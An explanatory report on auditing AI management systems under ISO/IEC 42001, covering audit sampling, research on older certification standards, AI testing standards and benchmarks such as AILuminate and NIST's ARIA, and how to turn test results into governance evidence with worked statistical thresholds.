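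If the ranking company has 30 people working on AI and more than one role, the estimate is 11.5 auditor days. Spread evenly, that is about two hours for each of the seven clauses and 38 controls, including the time to write the report. Auditors can read a test report and interview its author in two hours, but can hardly build an independent test of the software. Audit time also grows much more slowly than the organisation. A client with 170 people gets less than three times as many days as one with ten, so auditors of larger clients rely more on samples.

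### When the client withholds source code or data

Before the audit, the certification body must ask whether the client will withhold any relevant information because it is confidential or sensitive. ISO/IEC 42006 gives source code, raw data, and records about the design and effectiveness of controls as examples. The body then decides whether it can audit the management system adequately without that information. If it cannot, it must tell the client that the audit cannot take place until the client grants suitable access.

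The rule does not entitle auditors to see source code in every audit, and many audits may not need it. For example, an auditor can check that a release had the right approvals without reading the code. Raw data matter more for control A.7.4, because a client's summary is weaker evidence of data quality than the data themselves. The certification body decides whether to insist on access, but it loses or delays its own work if it does. ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006 do not require a certificate to state what the client withheld, so a customer will not learn this from reading it.

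### What a sample can miss

Auditors examine samples because they cannot read everything. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires "appropriate sampling" but does not set a sample size. It also requires auditors to tell the client, at the closing meeting and in the report, that their evidence came from a sample.

ISO's draft describes two ways to choose the sample. In judgement-based sampling, auditors rely on experience and look more closely at areas with recent changes or known risks. This can find faults quickly, but auditors cannot calculate how uncertain their conclusion is. In statistical sampling, they select items at random, so they can state a confidence level.

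A small random sample can easily miss a common fault. Suppose the ranking company has made 2,000 changes to its software and 5% of them lacked the required approval. An auditor who draws ten at random has about a 60% chance of seeing only approved changes, and would have to draw almost 60 to have a 95% chance of finding an unapproved one. An experienced auditor might do better by choosing changes made the night before a deadline, but could not then use the result to estimate the share of unapproved changes overall.

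Certification bodies may also audit only a sample of a client's offices if the offices all carry out the same activity. A group that trains models in one city and handles complaints in another does not qualify. According to UKAS (2026), the British accreditation body, the rules for clients with several offices did not change in substance when the world's accreditation bodies reissued them in 2026.

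### Whether older standards improved results

ISO 9001 and ISO 14001, the standard for environmental management, have existed long enough for researchers to study their effects. Audits for both follow the same rules as audits for ISO/IEC 42001.

Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, compared Californian companies that adopted ISO 9001 with similar companies that did not, in a matched sample of nearly 1,000. The adopters were much more likely to survive. Among surviving companies, adopters' sales, employment and average pay grew faster. Injury rates fell slightly, but total injury costs did not. These outcomes do not show whether the companies' products got better. Matching also cannot rule out that better-run companies were more likely to adopt the standard.

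In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), Potoski and Prakash examined more than 3,700 US facilities and found that joining ISO 14001 improved compliance with environmental regulations, an outcome that a regulator could observe. Cleaner facilities may be more likely to join, so they modelled the decision to join as well as the outcome to isolate the effect of the standard. This correction depends on its assumptions, but the result is some of the better evidence that a management system standard can change what an organisation does.

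In *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (2011), Aravind and Christmann found that certified facilities that had implemented ISO 14001 well had better environmental performance than those that had implemented it poorly. Some facilities had adopted the standard largely as a symbol, keeping the documents and the certificate without changing much of their daily work, as Power's critique would predict. The audits had not distinguished between the two groups, so a customer could not tell from the certificate how well a facility had implemented the standard.

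It is therefore plausible that ISO/IEC 42001 will help some organisations and change little at others. The effect sizes found for factories do not apply to AI, because a factory's emissions are easier to define than the harm an AI system does, and a factory changes more slowly than a model.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat provides the strongest evidence on how payment affects auditors. The state required plants with high pollution potential to submit yearly environmental audits, and the plants chose and paid their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, followed 473 plants for two years. For about half the plants, chosen at random, the researchers assigned auditors by lot, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent engineers to repeat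 some measurements. In the second year they also paid these auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, when the true share was 59%. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and plants responded by cutting pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations. The researchers introduced the changes together, so the trial cannot show how much each one contributed.

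Organisations seeking ISO/IEC 42001 certification also choose and pay their certification body, and may object to individual members of the audit team. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires the body to manage commercial pressure and to separate the certification decision from the audit, but the client can still switch to another body. The pressure might take a different form in AI. Auditors in Gujarat had to misreport a reading to get a plant under the state's limit. An AI company usually sets its own limit and runs its own test, so it can often pass without anyone reporting a false number.

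Accreditation is the closest equivalent to the repeat measurements by engineers in Gujarat. An accreditation body assesses the certification body, and its staff may observe an audit. This checks how auditors work, whereas the engineers checked whether the reported figures were right. An equivalent of the engineers' check for AI systems would be an independent team that reruns a random selection of clients' tests. This would probably cost less than sampling chimneys, provided that clients keep the tested version of the system and the data.

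Accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 is new. BSI (2026) announced in March that it was the first certification body to be accredited for the standard by all three of the American, British and Dutch accreditation bodies. *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* (Bureau Veritas, 2026) reported accreditation by the Italian body Accredia in July. Since January 2026, a single organisation, Global ACI, has managed the agreements under which accreditation bodies recognise each other's work (ANAB, *Global Accreditation Cooperation*).

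### Certificates and outcomes under ISO/IEC 42001

Official figures do not yet show how many organisations hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. ISO's annual survey counts certificates from accredited certification bodies. According to Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), the 2024 survey covered 16 standards, but not ISO/IEC 42001. It counted 1,474,118 certificates for ISO 9001 and 96,709 for ISO/IEC 27001.

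Even these totals may not be comparable from year to year. The ISO 9001 total rose 76% in one year from 837,978 in 2023, which is more likely to reflect a change in reporting than a rush of new certificates. Customers who only want to check a supplier can look up its accredited certificates in CertSearch, a global database. IAF (2025), the former international forum of accreditation bodies, described it as a way to verify certifications across supply chains.

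There is even less evidence on outcomes. *CORTEX* (2025), a proposal for scoring AI risks, cites two early studies that reported benefits after organisations implemented ISO/IEC 42001, one in logistics (Mazzinghy et al., 2025) and one in clinical settings (Ranjbar et al., 2024). The benefits included resilience, reputation and customer trust. A company could gain all of these from the certificate alone, even if its AI systems made as many harmful errors as before. Potoski and Prakash could compare certified and uncertified facilities because a regulator kept compliance records on both. A similar study of ISO/IEC 42001 would need records of AI failures that do not depend on which companies choose to look for them.

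## Which standard tests and benchmarks exist for AI systems?

Certification auditors mostly rely on tests the client has already run, so what they learn about an AI system depends on which tests exist and what records those tests produce. ISO and IEC publish general test methods separately from ISO/IEC 42001. Most public benchmarks come from other organisations.

The table lists the main ISO/IEC documents and the stage each has reached. "TS" stands for technical specification, which may contain requirements, and "TR" stands for technical report, which contains only information.

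| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| TS 42119-2 | Choosing tests by risk; tests of data and models | Published November 2025 |
| TS 42119-3 | Verification and validation by proof, simulation and evaluation | Second draft up for approval since February 2026 |
| TS 42119-7 | Red teaming | Approved project since April 2025 |
| TS 42119-8 | Systems that generate text | Approved project with a working draft |
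| 25059 | Quality model for AI systems | Published 2023; revision in draft |
| TS 25058 | Guidance on evaluating quality | Published January 2024; due for revision |
| TS 4213 | Performance of classifiers | Published 2022; broader successor in preparation |
| 24029 series | Robustness of neural networks | Parts 1 and 2 published; Part 3 in draft |
| TR 42106 | Matching the depth of benchmarking to the system | Published July 2026 |

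### Choosing tests by risk

Part 2 of the ISO/IEC 42119 series, the testing specification introduced earlier, takes its processes from ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119. The list of risks in Part 2 covers the development process and the system's functions, model, data, inputs and outputs. Testers estimate how severe and how likely each risk is, combine the two into a level of exposure, and rank the risks. Then they choose a treatment for each. This may be a test, but the organisation can also accept the risk, transfer it or prepare a contingency plan. ISO/IEC warn that treating one risk can cause or worsen another.

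A test can take several forms. To treat the career-break risk, the ranking company's engineers could count the applicants with a break in the training data, compare the model's errors for applicants with and without one, or, if the software keeps learning after release, repeat that comparison continuously.

They must also decide which cases to try. In equivalence partitioning, an established technique, they divide the possible inputs into groups whose members the system should treat alike, then test at least one case from each group. The company might use four groups: no break, a break of under one year, a break of one to three years, and a longer break. If its tests include only the first three, they cover 75% of the groups. This figure shows that a group is untested, which an overall error rate would not.

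Part 2 requires testers to document their work according to ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-3. The documents include a test plan, which directs the test runs, and status reports for people such as the project manager. An auditor can use these documents to trace a test back to the risk that prompted it and to find risks for which nobody planned a test. However, ISO/IEC 42001 does not require organisations to follow Part 2, so many clients will keep their records in other forms.

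### Testing the data and the model

Software testers usually test small units of code first, then check that the components work together, then test the whole system, and finally check whether it is acceptable to users. Part 2 adds two levels of testing for AI, data quality testing and model testing, which normally come after the unit tests. If a product contains several models, testers apply both levels to each one.

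Data quality tests check for problems that would produce a poor model, such as missing values, wrong labels or groups with too few examples. An auditor can compare the number of problems found with the organisation's own limits under control A.7.4. These counts are only useful if the record also identifies the dataset version.

Testers call the label they treat as correct the "ground truth", but ISO/IEC notes in its definition that this label does not always match the real world. If recruiters at the ranking company's customers used to reject good applicants with career breaks, the past data will label those applicants unsuitable, and software that repeats the recruiters' mistake will score well.

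Model tests check whether the model performs acceptably in its intended use. Testers must run them on data that the developers did not use to train the model or to choose between candidate models, because a model can do well on familiar cases but fail on new ones. The record should therefore show how the company divided its data. According to Part 2, it is also essential to repeat the first model tests periodically once the system is in use, which gives an auditor a series of comparable results.

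### Measuring a classifier

TS 4213 covers the performance of classifiers, which sort cases into classes such as "suitable" and "unsuitable". The AI Standards Hub catalogue page *ISO/IEC CD TR 42106* lists a new project, also numbered 4213, that will extend to regression, clustering and recommendation.

Most measures of a classifier start from four counts, known together as a confusion matrix. Suppose 10,000 people apply and 1,000 of them are suitable. The software marks 750 people as suitable, and 600 of them actually are.

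| | Marked suitable | Marked unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable | 600 true positives | 400 false negatives |
| Unsuitable | 150 false positives | 8,850 true negatives |

Precision and recall follow from these counts:

precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives) = 600 / 750 = 0.80

recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives) = 600 / 1,000 = 0.60

These values give the F1 score of 0.69 used earlier. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is much higher, at 94.5%. But software that rejected everyone would reach 90%, because most applicants are unsuitable. An auditor can calculate all of these measures from the four counts, but cannot calculate recall from accuracy alone.

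Fairness measures compare such figures between groups. One of the simplest is the equal opportunity difference:

equal opportunity difference = recall for group A − recall for group B

In the ranking company's first test for career breaks, the difference was 0.48 − 0.62 = −0.14. A value of zero means that suitable people in both groups have the same chance of being recognised. The measure excludes unsuitable applicants, so the software could still wrongly favour one group among them. Any bias in the labels that determine who counts as suitable also biases the measure. ISO/IEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2026) describes techniques for measuring bias at every stage from data collection to use.

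For a system that predicts a number, such as a salary, testers often use root mean squared error. They square each error, average the squares and take the square root, which gives large errors more weight. For a system that summarises text, they may count how many short sequences of words its summary shares with one written by a person.

### Proof and simulation

Tests can only try some of the possible inputs. Part 3 of the ISO/IEC 42119 series covers formal methods, simulation and evaluation, which complement tests. ISO returned the first final draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), to its committee in October 2025. A second final draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 3*, reached the approval stage in February 2026.

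Formal methods use mathematics to prove that a system has a stated property. In one approach, an engineer writes the permitted inputs, the neural network and the desired output as mathematical constraints, and then asks a program called a solver to find a violation:

permitted input AND network AND NOT desired output

Suppose a simple model gives an applicant a score of 0.6x + 0.2, where x is a mark between 0 and 1. The company wants to prove that the score never exceeds 0.9. A violation would need a mark above about 1.17, which is outside the permitted range. The solver therefore finds no solution, and the property holds for every permitted mark, including those nobody tried. If a violation did exist, the solver could return an example.

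Real networks may have millions of parameters, and verifying them is computationally hard. Engineers can first check a property on a smaller, approximate network. If the property fails there, they must check whether the same failure occurs in the original. If it doesn't, they refine the approximation and try again. The draft calls a method sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it confirms every true property. Methods that simplify the network can usually handle larger networks, but may not be complete.

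The record of a proof should contain the exact property, the version of the network and the solver's result. A counterexample is especially useful to an auditor, who can ask the engineers to run the system on it and observe the output. A successful proof covers only the specified property, so a proof that the score stays below 0.9 does not show that the network ranks applicants well.

Simulation suits systems that act in the physical world, such as self-driving cars and surgical robots. Engineers can create rare or dangerous situations without putting anyone at risk, vary one condition at a time, and test a system even when they cannot see inside it. They need at least a prototype first, whereas formal methods can start earlier. Simulation produces a list of scenarios and a log of what the system did in each. An auditor also needs to know how closely the simulation resembles the real world,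 which the log alone cannot establish.

The draft's evaluation methods include statistical checks such as calibration, which compares a model's confidence with its accuracy. If the ranking software gives each of 100 applicants a 70% chance of being suitable, about 70 of them should be suitable. A recruiter who relies on the percentages needs this check as well as the F1 score, because a model can sort applicants correctly even when its confidence is too high.

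### Robustness of neural networks

A system is robust if it keeps working when conditions change. A typical test changes an input in small ways that should not affect the result, such as slightly darkening a photograph of a dog, and checks that the classifier still recognises the dog.

The 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 gives an overview, and Part 2 gives a method for using formal proofs. Part 3, on statistical methods, went out for public comment in February 2026 as BSI's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2026).

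A proof can show that no change within a stated limit alters the result. A statistical test gives only an estimate, but it is often feasible for networks that are too large to verify. If the ranking company makes 3,000 random changes to the layout of applications and none alters a decision, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.1% of such changes would. Either way, an auditor needs to know which changes the company considered and how large they were, because a system that tolerates every change of layout may still react badly to a spelling mistake.

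### Red teaming and text-generating systems

Red teamers search for failures that a fixed list of test cases might miss. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*, part of the 42119 series, will give guidance on red teaming for all types of AI system. Its scope includes choosing objectives and routes of attack, planning and carrying out the assessment, and documenting the findings.

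If a red team reports no successful attacks, an auditor should ask how many people took part, how long they worked, what skills they had and which version they attacked. Two hours of casual attempts could produce the same result as two months of expert work. A successful attack is easier to use as evidence, because the company can replay it after a repair.

Part 8 concerns systems that answer written prompts with generated text. These systems need their own test methods because their answers are less predictable than a classifier's and a prompt often has no single correct answer. Singapore proposed the specification, and IMDA and Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) announced it in April as the first international standard of its kind. The specification builds on Singapore's testing tools, including AI Verify. ISO/IEC list it as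 an approved project for which a working group has prepared a draft.

The original proposal, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*, treats red teaming and benchmarking as complementary. A benchmark compares answers with criteria fixed in advance, while red teamers adapt their prompts to what they find. The proposal limits red teaming to attacks made through prompts, so a company would need other tests for attacks such as poisoning the training data.

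Singapore expects the specification to make results more reproducible and comparable. However, the proposal would describe what an assessment must cover without fixing quantities such as a minimum number of prompts. One laboratory could try 50 prompts and another 5,000, and both could follow the specification. That flexibility is sensible when systems and risks differ so much, but it means conformity with Part 8 alone will not make two results comparable. An auditor will still need the prompts, or at least their number and source, and the rules for judging the answers.

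### A checklist of qualities

ISO/IEC 25059 defines terms for describing what to test in an AI system. The 2023 edition divides AI system quality into eight characteristics: functional suitability, performance efficiency, compatibility, usability, reliability, security, maintainability and portability. Several have subdivisions that matter particularly for AI. For example, reliability includes robustness, and usability includes transparency and the user's ability to control the system.

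The model does not set pass marks. In a draft revision, ISO/IEC (2025) explain that an organisation can check whether its quality requirements are complete by comparing them with the list. If the ranking company has three requirements for accuracy and none for security, the comparison will show the gap, though the company may have a good reason for it. TS 25058 (ISO/IEC, 2024) gives guidance on evaluating a system against the model. An evaluation that follows the model gives an auditor a record of which qualities the company examined and which it left out.

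TR 42106, the report on benchmarking introduced earlier, compares this list with the measures that people use. In the final draft, ISO/IEC find that existing metrics mainly measure functional suitability, which is roughly whether the system does its task correctly. Metrics for reliability, maintainability, usability and security "appear not to be addressed". The finding rests on a list of common metrics that the draft calls incomplete, and methods such as those in the 24029 series do measure parts of reliability. Even so, it is a useful warning that a test file full of accuracy, precision and F1 scores may cover only one of the eight qualities.

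### Matching the depth of testing to the harm

ISO/IEC TR 42106, published on 20 July 2026, also considers how thoroughly an organisation should benchmark each system, including whether the effort could increase with the harm the system might do.

The simplest way to do this is to sort systems into risk classes. The report reviews several schemes, including the German Data Ethics Commission's five classes. Systems in the lowest class need only basic checks, those in the fourth need continuous monitoring and independent audits, and those in the fifth are banned. ISO/IEC see two weaknesses in this approach. It places each system on a single scale, although risks differ in kind as well as size. A table that multiplies severity by likelihood can also understate the risk, because people who judge from experience tend to underestimate the likelihood of rare events.

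The report therefore develops the idea of levels of specification. Each level would have its own table, with qualities such as reliability and security along one side and actions such as evaluating the model or checking the data along the other. Each cell would name the standard or procedure to use. An organisation that knew its system's level could look up which qualities to benchmark and how. An auditor could then compare the tests in the file with those the level required.

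This is still a proposal with large gaps. An earlier committee draft from ISO/IEC (2024) includes a sample table of eight qualities by eight actions for low-risk systems. Only five of its 64 cells name a standard. Some cells may be blank because a low-risk system needs no test there, but the row for data integrity is empty, and poor data can spoil even a simple system. The draft also says that potential for harm varies continuously, so any boundary between levels may be arbitrary.

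The same draft uses three cases to examine how much ISO/IEC 42001 helps with choosing benchmarks. In one, a company uses AI to recommend training courses, based on records of about 120,000 employees and 5,000 courses. The company measures success by how many recommended courses the employees in its test data took, and it is concerned about bias. The most relevant control, on impact assessment, does not name a measure to calculate for each group, such as precision or F1.

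In the second case, a customer service chatbot struggles with ambiguous questions. The control on verification and validation includes no measure for this, such as the average number of prompts a customer needs to recover from a misunderstanding. It also lacks a measure for the third case, a system that plans patients' care in hospital, where the stakes are much higher. The draft concludes that current approaches are necessary but not sufficient for choosing suitable benchmarks. Its risk classes call for more thorough risk assessment but do not specify what to measure.

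### AILuminate: a benchmark with grades

AILuminate is a ready-made benchmark that measures how often a general-purpose chatbot gives unacceptable answers to prompts meant to elicit them. MLCommons, a consortium of technology companies and researchers, released version 1.0 in December 2024.

The prompts cover 12 hazard categories: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, suicide and self-harm, hate, privacy, defamation, intellectual property, sexual content, and specialised advice on subjects such as medicine. MLCommons releases some prompts for practice and keeps about 12,000 others secret so that developers cannot train their systems on the official test. A set of AI models judges the answers against written rules.

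The system then receives one of five grades. The top grade has a fixed limit, but the limits for the other grades depend on a reference system that MLCommons built from small, openly available models. The last column of the table shows what the limits would be if the reference system gave unacceptable answers to 2% of prompts.

| Grade | Share of unacceptable answers | With a 2% reference |
|---|---|---|
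| Excellent | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% |
| Very good | Less than half the reference | 0.1% to 1% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference | 1% to 3% |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference | 3% to 6% |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference | Above 6% |

No system in the first round was rated excellent. Versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Google's Gemma 2 and Microsoft's Phi 3.5 were rated very good, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model were rated good, and OLMo, a research model from the Allen Institute for AI, was rated poor. Developers have since replaced all these models, so the grades are now useful mainly as an example of the method.

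MLCommons added a French version in 2025. That October, it released an early version of a benchmark for jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a system's safeguards. On average, the text models it tested gave safe answers about 20 percentage points less often under these attacks. A good grade on ordinary prompts is therefore weak evidence of how safely a system will respond to a determined attacker.

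An AILuminate result records a grade for a named system on a named version of the benchmark, given by an organisation that did not build the system. An auditor must check the versions of both the system and the benchmark, because a new reference system could change a grade even if the chatbot stayed the same. The official prompts are secret, which protects the test but also prevents the auditor from reading them. The result could help the ranking company choose a language model from a supplier. It would not show whether the finished software overlooks applicants with career breaks, because none of the 12 categories covers that.

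The value of a benchmark result depends largely on how the test was run and reported. In January 2026 NIST published a draft guide, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, which covers defining the objective, selecting a benchmark, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. An auditor could follow these steps in order to look for missing records, such as the model's settings or the uncertainty of the score.

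### ARIA: adding people to the test

NIST's ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) programme combines three kinds of test on the same application. In model testing, evaluators check whether the application can do what its developer claims. In red teaming, people try to make it fail. In field testing, people use it much as ordinary customers would, which can expose problems that a fixed set of questions or a hostile tester would miss.

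NIST chose three low-stakes tasks for its pilot, ARIA 0.1: discussing television series without revealing the plot, planning meals to suit a user's needs, and giving travellers reliable information. The first task is a proxy for a more serious one, since a system that reveals plots may also reveal confidential information.

NIST combined assessors' judgements of the conversations with the testers' own views in a measure called the Contextual Robustness Index. Its tree structure lets readers trace an overall score back to the judgements behind it. In its 2025 report on the pilot, NIST treated the exercise as a trial of the method, so the scores do not rank products.

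For an auditor, the conversations and judgements are richer evidence than a grade alone, because they show what happened when people used the application. They cost more to produce and are harder to repeat exactly, since different testers will hold different conversations. The ranking company could gather similar evidence by watching recruiters use the software on real vacancies. This could show whether recruiters reject low-ranked applicants without reading their applications, which would not affect the software's F1 score.

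## How can a test result be turned into evidence for a governance requirement?

Test results such as grades, error rates or files of test conversations describe an AI system, but ISO/IEC 42001 places its requirements on an organisation. To use a test result as evidence of conformity, the organisation has to link it to a requirement through a chain of records that an auditor can follow in either direction.

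### Nine links from requirement to repair

A hypothetical company runs a chatbot that answers customers' questions about savings. The company is not licensed to recommend particular investments, so any such recommendation is prohibited advice. It decides that prohibited advice must appear in fewer than 1% of relevant conversations, meaning those in which a customer asks what to do with their money.

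| Link | The invented company's version | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Define verification measures and criteria for using them (A.6.2.4); meet appropriate requirements before release (A.6.2.5) | Nobody knows which duty the test supports |
| Claim about the organisation | "We release a version only after checking that it rarely gives prohibited advice" | The result describes the chatbot but not the company |
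| Acceptance criterion | Prohibited advice in fewer than 1% of relevant conversations | Staff argue about what is acceptable after seeing the result |
| Measure | Share of relevant conversations in which the chatbot recommends a particular investment | Two testers count different things |
| Threshold fixed in advance | No failures in 299 conversations; plan dated 3 May | The company can choose a limit that fits the result |
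| Test | Version 4.2 holds 299 conversations that start from randomly chosen customer questions | The claim rests on opinion |
| Record | Version, settings, conversations, reviewers' judgements and date | Nobody can check or repeat the test |
| Decision | The release manager approves or stops version 4.2 | The result changes nothing |
| Corrective action | Find the cause of any failure, remove it and test again | The fault can return |

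The criterion and the threshold are easy to confuse. The criterion applies to every relevant conversation the chatbot will have. Nobody can observe those conversations in advance, so the test uses a sample, and the threshold sets which results from that sample count as a pass.

The 1% limit should come from the risk assessment. In *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) criticised the draft EU AI Act for requiring extensive documentation but no testable level of quality. In conventional engineering, they note, the risk assessor estimates the existing likelihood of a failure. For a trained model, they propose that the risk assessment set how rare the failure must be and that a test check whether the model achieves this. If the invented company expects 200,000 relevant conversations a year, a limit of 1% allows almost 2,000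 cases of prohibited advice. The manager who accepts the remaining risk under clause 6.1.3 should see that number as well as the percentage.

People often discover that records are incomplete only when they try to use them. The advisory chatbot that Paul and Nandy examined ran with a setting that adds randomness to its answers, but its operator did not log that setting for each request. Two customers could ask the same question and get contradictory advice, and the records would show no difference between their requests. In *Operationalizing Regulations into Code*, Quintino, Moura and Calegário (2026) describe a pilot study of how to choose a language model for programming. They had two people rate each model's answers but kept only the agreed scores, and they acknowledge that nobody can now calculate how often the raters agreed.

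*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) gives a more complete specification. Its evidence package contains the original scores, the model's settings, the seeds that fix its random choices, the confidence intervals, and checks for whether the model had already seen the test questions. An independent evaluator would rerun 2% of the submitted evaluations, much as the engineers in Gujarat repeated some of the auditors' measurements. The framework has not yet been validated empirically.

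### The argument between the test and the claim

An assurance case explains why 299 test conversations should reveal anything about 200,000 real ones, which even a complete set of records does not do. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) defines an assurance case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for its intended use. The argument is a hierarchy in which evidence supports the lowest claims, and those support the claims above them. Several safety standards for road vehicles and aircraft software promote the method.

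*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) divides an assurance case into claims, evidence and the argument that connects them. Tests without a claim lack focus, and their data may satisfy a procedure without helping anyone make a decision. The paper's main concern is that claims and evidence without a sound argument create only the appearance of assurance. This could easily happen at the invented company if its testers wrote 299 tidy, complete questions, while real customers sent fragments and pressed the chatbot when it declined to answer. The company would have a claim and a clean test result, but no good reason to think the result supports the claim.

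An assurance case can also combine technical and organisational claims. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) describes such a case for a computer model of British airspace. Under a top-level goal, the team makes claims about properties of the system and about the governance of its design, and it records justifications, such as why it chose a particular metric. The invented company could put three claims under the goal of controlling prohibited advice:

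- version 4.2 gives prohibited advice in fewer than 1% of relevant conversations;
- the release manager can stop a release, and uses that power;
- staff find and remove the causes of failures.

The test supports the first claim. The other two need evidence from meeting minutes, release records and interviews, so even a perfect test score would leave them unproven.

According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), the top-level claim should also set its boundaries by specifying the system and model versions, tasks, operating conditions, authority structure and criteria for acceptable risk. The case should also identify which changes require new validation. For the chatbot, these might include a new underlying model, document collection or customer group.

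The same paper warns against pooling pieces of evidence that depend on each other. If one AI model writes the test questions and also judges the answers, a type of prohibited advice that it does not recognise could be left out of the questions and missed in the answers. Running the test twice would then add little evidence.

An assurance case depends on the honesty of whoever writes it, which is usually the company seeking approval. *DEMM-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark for this weakness. It scores whether the recorded evidence is sufficient for a governance question, and measures overclaiming as the evidence is degraded in controlled ways. An auditor can make a similar check manually by setting aside one record, such as the release approval, and asking which claims the company could still support. If it could still support all of them, the argument did not depend on the approval.

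### From a goal to something measurable

Goal-question-metric, which comes from software engineering, is one method for the middle of the chain, where a broad aim becomes a number. A team states a goal, asks questions that would show whether it has reached the goal, and chooses a metric to answer each question. For the goal of controlling prohibited advice, the invented company might ask how often the chatbot gives it, how soon staff notice, and how often the same fault recurs. The first metric could be the failure rate, which comes from testing the chatbot. The other two could be the number of days from first occurrence to detection and the share of faults that return within six months, neither of which is a test of the chatbot.

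*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) applies the method to the EU AI Act's requirement that providers of general-purpose models publish a summary of their training data. The assessment starts with 42 goals, each combining a quality such as completeness with one section of the summary, and ends with 242 metrics. Even the field for the provider's name and contact details becomes two metrics, because a provider might fill in one and not the other. The reason for every metric can be traced, but the list is long, and a company could score well on most of it while failing on the few items that matter most.

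*Computable Gap Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Governance in Children's Centres* (2026) turns UNICEF guidance into auditable measures and aims for a much shorter list. For each requirement, it calls for at least one process metric, one outcome metric and one remediation metric, each with a data source, a sampling frequency and a baseline. This is a sensible minimum for the chatbot too. The share of releases that staff tested, the rate of prohibited advice and the share of faults that recur would together cover more of the management system than three different accuracy scores.

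The values-criteria-indicators-observables model puts more emphasis on judgement. *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022) sets it out as VDE SPEC 90012, a specification from the German electrical engineering association VDE. Values are broad concerns, and the specification covers five: transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability. Criteria define what it means to fulfil or violate a value. People usually cannot observe a criterion directly, so indicators serve as signs of it. Observables are what an assessor can see or measure.

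One transparency criterion is dataset documentation, and one of its indicators is whether the developer has documented the origin of the data. The observables run from A, for structured datasheets with detailed information on how and by whom the data were collected and handled, to G, for no documentation. An assessor can assign a grade by reading the documentation, without running the system.

Hauschke and Hildebrandt stress that nobody can deduce the lower levels from the higher ones. At each step, people have to negotiate a new decision about what matters. For the chatbot, "reliability" does not logically imply "no recommendations of particular investments", and that rule does not imply the 1% figure. The specification sets no minimum grade, but companies, users or public authorities can set one. The method therefore helps a company choose and explain its measures but does not set the threshold.

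### Process, resource and product metrics

*Towards a Responsible AI Metrics Catalogue* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2023) covers the parts of governance that a test of the system cannot assess. It derives 11 process metrics for accountability from a review of 40 academic studies and 24 other documents. Five concern responsibility, such as defined roles and staff training. Four concern auditability, such as keeping records of where data and models came from. The other two concern redress: reporting and responding to incidents, and building in backup components.

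The catalogue links each process to resources and products. Resource metrics cover the laws, guidelines and tools that people need to carry out the process. Product metrics cover the outputs of the process, not the AI system itself. For example, training uses guidelines and produces certificates, auditing produces audit reports, and a risk-tolerance process produces a policy document.

| Type of metric | Question for the invented company | Possible evidence |
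|---|---|---|
| Process | Does the company have a process for reporting and handling prohibited advice? | Procedure, interviews, a trace of one incident |
| Resource | Do staff have the rules and tools they need? | Definition of prohibited advice, incident software |
| Product | Has the process produced the expected documents? | Incident reports and responses |
| Test of the AI system | How often does the chatbot give prohibited advice? | Scores and conversations |

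The last row is not in the catalogue. Xia and colleagues wanted to provide metrics for accountability, because they found that collections from NIST and the OECD had none and concentrated on technical properties of models. An organisation needs both technical and accountability metrics. If its training certificates are in order but its chatbot fails one conversation in ten, the training may be teaching the wrong things.

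Most metrics in the catalogue have yes-or-no answers, which Xia and colleagues describe as a first step. An hour of training and a demanding two-week course could both earn a "yes". The catalogue therefore also lists points for an assessor to consider, such as whether the training differs by role and keeps up with new developments. The assessor still has to judge how well the company does these things.

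### How many conversations are enough

The invented company now needs a threshold for its test. Suppose the chatbot's true failure rate is exactly 1%, which is just too high. The chance that it gets through n independent conversations without a failure is:

chance of no failures = 0.99ⁿ

The company wants this chance to be at most 5%, so that an unacceptable chatbot would rarely pass:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

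n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

The smallest whole number that works is 299. If the true rate were above 1%, a clean run would be even less likely. A run of 299 conversations without a failure therefore supports the claim of "fewer than 1%" at 95% confidence. This means that a chatbot that did not meet the criterion would pass the test at most 5% of the time, not that the claim has a 95% chance of being true.

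If the company wants to allow one failure, it must add the chance of exactly one:

0.99ⁿ + n × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

The left side is 0.0502 with 472 conversations and 0.0498 with 473, so the company needs 473. A good chatbot is more likely to pass the larger test.

| True failure rate | Chance of passing: no failures in 299 | Chance of passing: at most one in 473 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 92% |
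| 0.5% | 22% | 32% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% |

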